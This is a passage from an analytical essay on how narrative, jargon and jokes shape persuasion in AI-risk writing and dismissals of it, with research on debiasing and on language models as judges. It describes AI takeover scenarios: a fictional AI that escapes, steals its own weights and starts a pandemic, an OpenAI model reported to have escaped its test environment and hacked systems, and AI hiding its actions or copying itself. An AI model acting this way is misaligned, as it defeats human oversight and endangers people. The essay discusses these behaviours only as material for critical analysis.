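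The simulation probably overstates the harm so far. It assumes that the signal disappears completely, but employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024. It also suggests that reputation and other visible facts account for only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. But Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' bids and the time they spent on applications, so the low figure may partly mean that reputation is a poor guide to who spends time on applications. In the same data, workers with better reputations were more likely to earn five stars. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the months after the tool arrived.

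Another replacement is to check the work itself, as journals do. This takes people away from other work, and 42 percent more papers means a lot more checking. Software that detects AI writing takes less of their time, but it doesn't check whether the claims are true. A reader who relied on it would reject a sound argument that a model had translated and accept a bad one that a person had written.

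Some signals of quality should still work when writing is easy, because authors risk a loss after publication. Suppose an author publishes a dated forecast and would lose trust worth 20 hours of work if it were wrong. If careful authors are wrong a quarter of the time and careless ones three quarters of the time, their expected losses are 5 and 15 hours. When publishing brings a benefit worth 10 hours, only careful authors will want to make such forecasts. A language model can improve the wording of a forecast without making it any less likely to be wrong. But this signal works only if someone records whether forecasts were right, readers may have to wait years for the result, and authors could not be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction.

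## Do AI risk essays and dismissals of them rely on these effects?

Critics of AI risk essays say that storytelling makes them convincing, and defenders say the same about the jokes in dismissals. To show that an essay relies on some feature of its style, a critic would need to show that the feature is in the text, that deleting it would leave the reasons as strong as before, and that readers find the essay less convincing without it. A close reading can settle the first two points, but the third takes an experiment in which some people read the essay as published and others read it without the feature.

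Nobody seems to have run that experiment on a well-known essay about AI risk, whether a warning or a dismissal.

### The nearest experiments

Field's survey of AI experts came closest. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts: a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; a sober excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; an older warning about several technologies; or a news article that did not mention extinction. Participants' opinions barely changed, and the four texts did not differ significantly in their effects. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so a difference between two texts would have had to reach about *d* = 0.6 to be significant. The texts also made different arguments, so even a clear difference would not have shown that style was the cause. One participant complained of "the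 usual dramatic narrativization of events", so vividness may put some experts off.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 percent before the talk to 56.9 percent after it. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points and nobody lowered their estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

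Newcomers would change their estimates most if a good speaker's delivery had persuaded them, but also if the arguments were new to them. No comparison group heard the same arguments in a duller talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree. Soares co-wrote both the paper and the book, and he gave the talk. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but the survey did not test what they had understood.

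Two other studies varied a single feature. In a March 2024 survey described by UC Merced, people read that experts expected AI to threaten many jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed. If the same holds for predictions of extinction, a near date in a title may frighten readers less than expected. In an informal poll by AI Impacts, adding counterarguments to an argument for AI risk reversed the direction of its effect, according to a reader's comment. The counterarguments an essay omits may therefore influence readers more than its wording does.

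### The story and the model in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with five research supplements. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, argues that AI 2027 relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the devices. The story has thriller scenes in which a troubled president wonders whose side the AIs are on, and its language starts neutral and later becomes emotional. When it reaches Agent-3, the third of its five AI systems, it moves to a White House briefing, so readers learn that officials are impressed but not how anyone built the system. Agent-2 improves because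 datacentres produce training data "day and night". Marcus objects that this method had worked well for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but not for questions like the effect of a tariff.

The features Marcus describes are there, but some of them are relevant to the argument. A president's beliefs affect whether anyone slows the race down, so the briefing matters to the ending. It isn't evidence that Agent-3 is possible, however, and a reader caught up in the politics may not notice that. Marcus also uses ridicule himself when he compares the technical terms to Star Trek. One of them, "iterated distillation and amplification", is a training method that researchers had already proposed, though that doesn't show it would work by 2027.

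The supplements are where one would look for the missing reasons. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the one that forecasts when AI will outdo human programmers. Part of that forecast extrapolates the length of task that an AI system can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40 percent to a curve on which this length first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time. The total time for all the doublings is then

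4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

So the length becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The first 36 doublings, which multiply it by about 69 billion, take 44 months, and the infinitely many remaining doublings take one more month. When a Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely arrival date for a superhuman programmer was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Data about current AI abilities gives little support to a forecast that hardly depends on them.

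titotal had other objections. The forecasters had put no uncertainty on the 10 percent figure, and one of their reasons for the curve pointed the other way. They argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But that would make progress look faster than it was, since the later models would reach the public with less delay.

The authors paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed to correct them. They did not accept that the mistakes undermined their main conclusion, that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also challenged critics to produce a better model. titotal answered that people should make plans that work under extreme uncertainty instead of relying on a poor model just because it is the best available.

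The story depended partly on the timelines model, but less than the model's graphs would lead a reader to expect. Its authors say they wrote the story and the supplements in parallel and used the timelines model mostly as a check, though they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimated that the model took about 5 percent as much effort as the story. Other supplements mattered more, and the figures for computing power went straight into the story. This mismatch is the best evidence that "AI 2027" borrowed credibility from technical material, as in the *mathiness* that Romer complained of, but nobody has tested whether readers would believe the story less without the graphs.

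The title *AI 2027* also suggests more confidence than its authors had. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, says they were never confident that AI matching top human experts would arrive in 2027. At publication, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 2027 was the likeliest single year, but his median, the date by which he gave such AI a 50 percent chance of arriving, was 2028. Lifland's median was 2031. By January 2026 their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and to 2035, partly because of corrections to the model. A later update in 2026 made the forecasts slightly earlier again. A footnote in the original explained the difference between the likeliest year and the median, but someone who had only heard the title would not have seen it.

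### Five likely steps

A story comes true only if every step in it happens, so each added step can only make the whole less likely. This is the *conjunction problem*. Suppose that a scenario has five steps, and that each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

A reader who finds each step likely should therefore still expect the story not to come true.

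People often misjudge how likely a story is because detail can make it feel more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda who had cared about discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But *The As-If Machine* (2026), which reports on an AI tool that helps people write scenarios about what distant policy risks could mean for their own lives, warns that more detail doesn't always make a story more credible. A user can take the story in a direction that no longer fits an earlier detail.

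Marcus mentions Linda and then does a calculation of his own. He supposes that "AI 2027" needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5 percent chance and multiplies. The answer depends heavily on that 5 percent:

| Chance of each step | All five steps happen | All eight steps happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 26 billion |
| 50% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% |

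Marcus calls his figure generous but gives no evidence for it. He also assumes that the steps are independent, which he says is for simplicity. But in the story, an AI system that is good at research makes later breakthroughs more likely. His conclusion that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid therefore sounds more precise than it is.

The calculation also applies to only one story. If there were three independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 33 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. Real routes to catastrophe share some steps, such as someone building a very capable system, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be much higher than the chance of any one story. Each added step also makes a reassuring story less likely. If safety depends on a company noticing that its AI has a bad goal, admitting it, fixing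 it and persuading its rivals to do the same, and each step has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all four is 41 percent.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group wrote a scenario because they thought there were no good ones that tried to play events all the way through. Such a scenario will almost certainly be wrong in its details, but those details make it easier to criticise than a general claim such as "AI progress could get out of hand". It has to specify who notices what and when, so critics can find the step they doubt. Marcus could object to the training data for Agent-2 only because the story describes where it came from.

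Dates also let people check a scenario against events. In their 2026 update, the authors judged that progress was going at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the scenario. They thought their section on automated coding in early 2026 had been very accurate, but the Chinese government had not consolidated the country's AI projects as they had predicted. This was their own assessment, but others can check the same predictions. Marcus had doubted that AI systems would be much help with AI research for years, and on that point events so far have matched the scenario better than his view.

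This defence works only if readers treat the scenario as something to criticise. Someone who reads it as a thriller, and remembers the ending but not the assumptions, will find it vivid but won't be in a position to criticise those assumptions.

### Parables in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Several practised readers struggled with the prose of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, so it is a poor example of easy reading being mistaken for truth. Transformer's *Book Review* agrees with many of the book's concerns but calls it a chore to read and objects to its "torturous sentence structures". A hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason criticizes the parables as stilted. However, Transformer's reviewer notes that others called the book extremely readable, and *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) praises its persuasive prose while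 doubting its thesis.

A parable can persuade without being easy to read. In one parable from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a king orders alchemists to make gold from lead and threatens to kill any who fail, along with their whole village. In one critic's reading, the gold is godlike AI, which companies will never build. Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for an AI with the right goals, which they think companies will fail to build before it is too late. Because the parable illustrates both of these conflicting conclusions equally well, it can't be evidence for either.

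Some of the book's comparisons also provide evidence for its claims. Evolution favoured people who liked energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories. This is a real case in which a process selected for one thing and produced a desire that can be satisfied without it, so it supports the claim that training could do the same. Because the case is real, critics can also say where the comparison fails. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to run tests or made changes.

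The book also tells a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable, which escapes, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Collier argues in *More Was Possible* that the story depends on *fast takeoff*, a sudden leap from below human ability to far above it. She says the book's claim that humanity gets only one chance depends on it too, since a gradual rise would let people learn from weaker systems. She found only two sentences on the idea in the introduction and no defence of it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but Collier still thinks they do. Kraus also says the book does not make clear why there would be a clean break between systems people can safely study and systems that can kill everyone.

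If Collier is right, the story may hide a missing argument, because readers who have seen Sable improve very quickly in the story may not ask why they should expect that. Marcus found a similar gap between Agent-1 and Agent-5. This charge is more serious than bad prose, but it also needs testing. Researchers could give some readers the book without the Sable chapters and see whether they find fast takeoff less likely than readers of the full book do.

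Kraus uses the story to find weak points in the case. Sable, the story's AI, thinks in a language its developers can't interpret, and they continue anyway. It steals a copy of itself because security is poor. People could change both the decision to continue and the poor security. Kraus also finds it implausible that developers would do no real safety testing on a system that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

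One reader responded to Transformer's review by asking whether the reviewer disagreed with any of the book's arguments or only with its style. The reviewer had raised some objections, including that humans keep monkeys around even though we could use the space. The reader replied that human activity has endangered more than half of primate species. This disagreement was about the book's conclusion, and judging the book's style could not have settled it.

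### Jokes, cats and toasters

The best-known dismissal, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), is older than any of these warnings. It is the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, published on his site Idle Words. He gives eleven arguments against the idea that a self-improving AI will take over, then ten about how believing it affects people. His main target is a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he sets out its premises clearly at the start.

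Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a shorter case against Yudkowsky and Soares. The investor Marc Andreessen was even more confident in a 2023 essay arguing that AI will save the world. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is not alive and won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

The same test of deleting a feature works on these texts:

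| Feature | Example | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | Cegłowski's robot comedian improves itself until everyone dies laughing | Bostrom's argument, unanswered |
| Science-fiction comparison | Cegłowski calls computers taking over the world a staple of the genre | Nothing about how likely it is |
| Appeal to common sense | Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier | The claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee control |
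| Confident brevity | Reason says that language models are "prediction without steering" | The claim that they can't pursue goals or act, which needs evidence |
| Appeal to common sense | Andreessen's toaster | The claim that only living things can have goals |

Cegłowski admits that his robot comedian is a caricature and says he wants to vaccinate his audience against the argument. The joke may well do that, by making the idea seem absurd before they have examined it. His comparison with science fiction works in a similar way, and one critic replied that it attacks the source of the idea instead of the idea itself. But to argue that complex minds have complex motives, Cegłowski himself cites a cartoon robot that despairs on learning that its purpose is to pass the butter.

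Cegłowski's joke about the cat contains a real argument, but plenty of people do get cats into carriers, using food, closed doors or a firm grip, and people decide where most pet cats live. His own last substantive argument is that intelligence belongs to whole civilisations, not to individual minds. If so, one man and one cat are the wrong comparison for what humans can do to cats. The argument about civilisations still counts against the idea of a lone AI outwitting everyone, unless the AI can copy itself and divide up the work.

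At least one of the eleven arguments supports the case for worrying about AI. Cegłowski says that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing a flawless moral code for an AI that keeps rewriting itself. That is a reason to share Bostrom's fear that nobody could make such an AI safe. It counts against worrying only if nobody can build the AI either.

He also asks his audience to take an outside view, so that if people in robes present an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming, their robes are a reason to doubt them. This is close to Alexander's advice on arguments one can't assess, which Cegłowski cites, and it can be sensible for the same reasons. But it works only if people who believe true things look different from people who believe false ones. The physicists in Cegłowski's opening example, who wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere,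 settled the question by doing the calculation, not by asking whether it sounded like something a crank would say.

Reason's main argument doesn't depend on style. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, which makes every intelligent system a dangerous agent by definition, even though an economist can understand markets without directing them. This would be a good objection if their case rested only on the definition, but they also argue that training a system to succeed at tasks teaches it to act as if it wants to succeed, and that companies are deliberately building systems that act on their own. Kraus recounts their example of Stockfish, a chess program that defends its pieces and lays traps as if it wants to win, though it isn't alive, like the toaster Andreessen compares AI to.

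What Reason says about language models is now out of date. It accepts that companies build systems that act, but says that engineers design the parts that plan and set goals by traditional methods. Companies now also train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks, and the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems was clearly able to act in the world. Even if language models had never been able to do this, other kinds of AI might be. A safety researcher made this point in a comment on *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a sceptical essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport. The researcher agreed that language models won't lead to superintelligence, but didn't think this was a reason to stop discussing it.

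Jokes may also outlast the arguments around them. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended Cegłowski's 2016 talk and repeated its joke about the cat, the phrase "Religion 2.0" and his description of AI risk as string theory for programmers. He meant that nobody could test it by experiment. That was fair at the time, but researchers can now test at least some of the steps in the argument on existing systems.

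The dismissals could be right even so. Without its jokes, Cegłowski's talk would still raise the question of whether intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct and assess popular objections as philosophical arguments. One objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, which was also Cegłowski's closing theme.

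### Weapons that work for either side

Scott Alexander, who wrote up the story in "AI 2027", had earlier distinguished two kinds of persuasion. A *symmetric weapon*, such as violence or rhetoric, works equally well for true and false claims, so being convinced by one is no evidence that a claim is true. An *asymmetric weapon* works better for true claims. Careful debate should be one, because the side that is right will usually find more evidence and better replies.

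By this standard the thriller scenes, the parables and the robot comedian are all symmetric. Forum users who discussed titotal's critique disagreed about how much that matters. One was suspicious of gripping stories by default. Another replied that dozens of people, if not hundreds, had commented on drafts of "AI 2027" before the publicity began, so the authors had debated the substance first. But Lifland said that almost none of the reviewers he sent the later drafts to had looked at the timelines model, so the review was probably weakest on the part where titotal found the mistakes. The first user also argued that influencing public debate depends largely on status and prestige, so anyone who criticises titotal for pursuing them should criticise "AI 2027" too.

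Some evidence suggests that readers respond to facts more than to persuasive technique. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers had an AI system talk to people about conspiracy theories they believed, and removed one feature at a time. When the system gave relevant facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points (*d* = 0.57), about as much as with the standard version. At least half of the effect probably remained when the researchers halved the length of the system's replies or warned people that it would try to persuade them. Only a version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments was clearly weaker.

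Nobody has done this kind of experiment with AI risk essays. If the result carries over, removing the drama from "AI 2027" or the jokes from Cegłowski's talk would reduce their persuasiveness less than removing their evidence. But a conversation that answers a person's own doubts is very different from an essay. Facts can also help a false argument, because a writer can choose true ones that all support it. Other studies cited in *The As-If Machine* found that chatbots can increase belief in conspiracy theories.

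"AI 2027" would be equally gripping whether or not its events were about to happen, and Cegłowski's robot would be equally funny whether or not anything like it could happen. A reader who notices a symmetric weapon like these should ignore its pull. The reader should count it against the conclusion only if false claims attract better storytellers or funnier speakers than true ones, and nobody has shown that for either side of this dispute.

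## What can a reader do to correct for these effects?

Readers who notice a gripping scene or a good joke can try to ignore it, but they can't tell how much it influenced their opinion. The corrections with the best evidence instead give readers a specific task. They can ask whether a statement is true when they first read it, which weakens the truth effect. They can also try to explain the matter themselves, or imagine that the evidence had pointed the other way.

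### Answer a question or write an explanation

Cruz and Lombrozo tested two tasks that might reveal the gaps that jargon hides. In Study 3A, 1,026 people each read one explanation with jargon and one without. About half read circular explanations and the rest complete ones. After rating each explanation, they spent at least 30 seconds on a question that only the complete version answered, and then rated the explanation again. For example, one circular explanation was that burning scented candles changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. The question was how the chemicals cause those changes.

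In Study 3B, 512 people read four circular explanations, two of them with jargon. They then explained each phenomenon in their own words and rated the originals again. These are the average satisfaction ratings out of 7 before and after each task, worked out from the published coefficients:

| Explanation and task | With jargon | Without jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, answered a question (3A) | 3.82 → 3.59 | 2.86 → 3.05 |
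| Complete, answered a question (3A) | 4.50 → 4.29 | 4.29 → 4.24 |
| Circular, wrote an explanation (3B) | 3.91 → 3.50 | 2.83 → 2.96 |

Both tasks roughly halved the advantage that jargon gave to circular explanations. It fell by 0.41 points after the question (95 percent interval 0.17 to 0.64) and by 0.55 after the writing (0.37 to 0.72). For complete explanations, the advantage fell by 0.16, which was not statistically significant. After writing, people saw more gaps in circular explanations with jargon (up 0.54 points) but hardly any more in those without jargon (up 0.06).

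The table also shows that the question lowered ratings of *complete* explanations with jargon by about 0.2 points, as much as it lowered those of circular ones, so the difference between the two stayed at about 0.7 points. People had become harsher about jargon but no better at telling a complete explanation from a circular one. Perhaps some of them couldn't remember the answer and blamed the explanation for leaving it out. A reader who still has the text can avoid this mistake by checking whether the answer is there.

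Neither study had a group that just waited and rated the explanations again. Fading memory of the wording could by itself have brought the ratings with and without jargon closer together. But that would not easily explain why people saw more gaps only in the explanations with jargon.

Writing an explanation also made people slightly better at judging their own ability. The correlation between their predictions and other people's ratings rose from 0.06 to 0.16 among those who had read jargon and left it out of their explanations, and from 0.15 to 0.30 among those who had read plain text.

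Writing is also easier to do alone, because the researchers in Study 3A had to supply the question. A reader of an AI risk essay could close it and write down how each event is supposed to lead to the next. This shows which steps the reader can't yet explain. It may not change the reader's conclusion, since explaining policies did not reliably moderate people's opinions of them.

### Imagine that the evidence pointed the other way

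Explaining an argument does little to counter a reader's wish for it to be right. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that many biased judgements come from people failing to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In one experiment, participants evaluated new evidence on a social issue. In the other, they tested an impression of someone's personality. The researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either with direct instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. They asked others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request to be fair did.

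This makes sense because most people already think they are being fair, and an instruction to be fair doesn't specify what they should do differently. They can, however, answer the question "Would I have found this study convincing if it had come out the other way?"

A later test concerned *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), experts who listed arguments against a figure they had been given were less influenced by it. In a second experiment, the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments added together, so the counterarguments seem to offset the anchor's effect without removing it. A reader who first sees a 90 percent estimate of the chance of extinction, or an estimate of one in a million, could therefore list a few reasons why that figure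 might be wrong before settling on their own.

Fluency can distort a reader's attempt to correct a judgement as well as the judgement itself, so thinking of a few reasons against an argument may work better than thinking of many. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to think of either two or ten ways a historical conflict could have ended differently. Those who had to think of ten found the actual outcome *more* inevitable. Apparently, they struggled to think of so many and took the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives.

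These experiments tested whether considering the opposite reduces the influence of existing beliefs and of suggested numbers, so they don't show that it protects anyone from smooth prose or jargon. An argument full of technical terms could sound just as impressive with its conclusion reversed. Noticing this is still useful, because an argument that supports both conclusions equally well gives no reason to prefer either.

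### Put it in plain words

The most common advice is to restate the argument in plain language. Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) gives a strict version, in which people must restate their claims without the disputed word or any synonym. Suppose two people disagree about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one has to say that the tree makes the air vibrate and the other that nobody has the experience of hearing it, and they find that they agree.

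The exercise also exposes circular explanations. For example, the "mnemonic retention profile" was supposed to explain why people forget names, but no explanation is left without "memory", "mnemonic", "retention" or any other word for remembering.

No experiment seems to have tested whether paraphrasing an argument makes readers better at judging it. In Study 3B, which comes close, people explained the phenomena in their own words and mostly left out the jargon, but they were trying to give a good explanation, not restate the one they had read. Paraphrasing may also not be enough, since retelling an explainer video lowered trainee teachers' confidence less than applying its ideas did. So a paraphrase is probably more useful as preparation for asking questions than as a test in itself.

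A reader who dislikes a claim may paraphrase it in a form that is easier to reject. One safeguard is to ask whether the author would accept the paraphrase.

### A warning and a dismissal

Here is an invented warning:

> Frontier systems acquire emergent capabilities faster than oversight can scale. Past that threshold, loss of control is no longer a risk but a trajectory.

And here is an invented dismissal:

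> Every transformative technology has matured through iterative deployment. Aviation and medicine became safe through feedback, and AI will follow the same sociotechnical learning curve.

The same steps work on both:

| Step | Warning | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | AI systems gain abilities faster than people get better at checking them. Once people can't check everything, they will lose control. | People made flying and medicine safe by finding out what went wrong and fixing it. They will do the same with AI. |
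| Ban a key word | Without "control": the systems will do things that people don't want and can't stop. | Without "safe": AI will do less and less harm as people learn from the harm it has done. |
| List the premises | Abilities grow faster than checking. There is a point at which people can't check everything. | Flying and medicine improved in this way. AI is like them. |
| Find the missing step | Why people who can't check everything couldn't stop a system that misbehaved | Why the first serious failures would be small enough to learn from |
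| Reverse the conclusion | Abilities grow faster than checking, so companies will use only what they can check, and people will stay in control. | Flying and medicine killed many people before they became safe, so AI will too. |

The reversed warning looks weak because it rests on the unsupported assumption that companies will be careful, but the original also rests on one, that nobody will be able to respond. Directors can't check everything their company's employees do either, yet they can still dismiss them. Anyone making the original argument would have to explain why AI is different, perhaps by arguing that a system could hide what it was doing or copy itself elsewhere.

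The reversed dismissal is based on the same history as the original and is at least as plausible, so we can't infer from that history how much harm AI will do before people learn to prevent it. To rule out a catastrophe, the writer would have to show that dangerous systems will fail in small ways first, and that people will notice these failures and fix their cause in time.

Neither gap shows that the conclusion is false. Both concern what happens between a system's first serious failure and people's response to it, so a reader could next look for evidence about that period, such as how AI companies have discovered misbehaviour so far and how long they took to stop it.

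### Hard-to-read print

If easy reading makes people careless, making the text harder to read might help. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 students three problems whose obvious answers are wrong. The students who read them in a faint, small font made fewer mistakes.

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of more than 7,000 participants. The hard-to-read font slowed people down slightly but made no difference to how many problems they solved. It didn't help because a faint font makes every word equally hard to read, so readers get no hint about which step needs checking.

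### Ask a language model

A reader short of time could have a language model do the paraphrasing, but the model may change the claim. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models often turned limited findings into general ones, as when "the treatment helped patients in this trial" becomes "the treatment helps patients". The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem. All the models tested are now old, but the newer ones among them tended to do worse.

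Editing can also hide gaps in an argument. If a model tidies an essay and changes "could" to "will", a careful reader can no longer see that the original claim was only about what might happen.

Asking a model for a verdict brings other problems. Zheng and colleagues (2023), cited in *DesignTaste* (2026), looked for biases in model judges linked to an answer's position, its length and whether the judge had written it. In one test, they padded 23 answers by repeating points in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer in 91 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9 percent. So padding swayed some models even more than it sways people, but it rarely swayed the best model at the time.

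The test closest to judging arguments about AI risk is in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Baig and colleagues showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by a model, and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60 percent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77 percent of the time.

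The models have two weaknesses that matter to a reader who asks one for a second opinion. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave proposals too much credit for answering the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to focus on this. A model might similarly favour an essay that answers its own opening question neatly, even if the answer is wrong.

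Being good at other tasks did not seem to help. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models could be noise.

The test is limited because it measures only agreement with ten researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Proposals written for specialists are also quite different from essays for the public.

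Readers also have reason to be cautious about objections written by models. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared research proposals by models with papers by people, without knowing which were which. The models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. If the same is true of criticism, a model's rebuttal of an essay will look better than it is.

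Models are more useful for jobs whose results the reader can check. The reader can ask a model to list the essay's premises, each with the sentence it comes from, and compare the list with the text. A model can also check a calculation or make the strongest case for each side. A reader who does ask for a verdict can check it by asking again with the two essays in the opposite order.

### How much should readers trust the result?

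People who learn about all these effects may start to distrust anything well written. That is no improvement unless it makes them better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Suppose three readers each give a surprising claim a 10 percent chance of being true and then read an essay in its favour:

| Reader | Essays for true claims that convince | Essays for false claims that convince | Belief if convinced | Belief if not convinced |
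|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no correction | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Distrusts everything more | 45% | 30% | 14% | 8% |
| Looks for missing steps | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |

The second reader is convinced half as often as the first but learns no more when convinced. This reader also learns less when an essay fails to convince, because many more essays for true claims now fail.

Jargon can deserve some trust, too. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that it may be reasonable to treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for something that experts understand. Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, argue that when a circular explanation includes detail from a more basic level, the insight people feel is not an illusion, because the detail suggests where the real explanation lies. A sensible reader follows up such a hint instead of treating it as the explanation.

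In the invented figures above, looking for missing steps raises the reader's belief after a convincing essay only from 14 to 18 percent. Close reading can show that a conclusion doesn't follow, but not that the premises are true. If a reader can't check any of the premises, Alexander's policy of keeping one's earlier opinion is still safer. But readers can often check some of them, and a list of missing steps gives them precise questions to ask an expert. An expert is likely to give a more useful answer to "Why couldn't people stop such a system?" than to "Is AI dangerous?"

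It may help to discuss an argument with someone who disagrees and then rely only on the opinions one still holds strongly. The researchers who judged proposals for TASTE at first agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, little more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Researchers from different pairs still agreed on only 49 percent of the revised judgements, but they agreed on 68 percent of those in which a researcher reported strong confidence. The 68 percent figure comes from just 65 comparisons, however, and from people who worked in the field. Lay readers' confidence may be a poorer guide, because they know less about what they could be missing.
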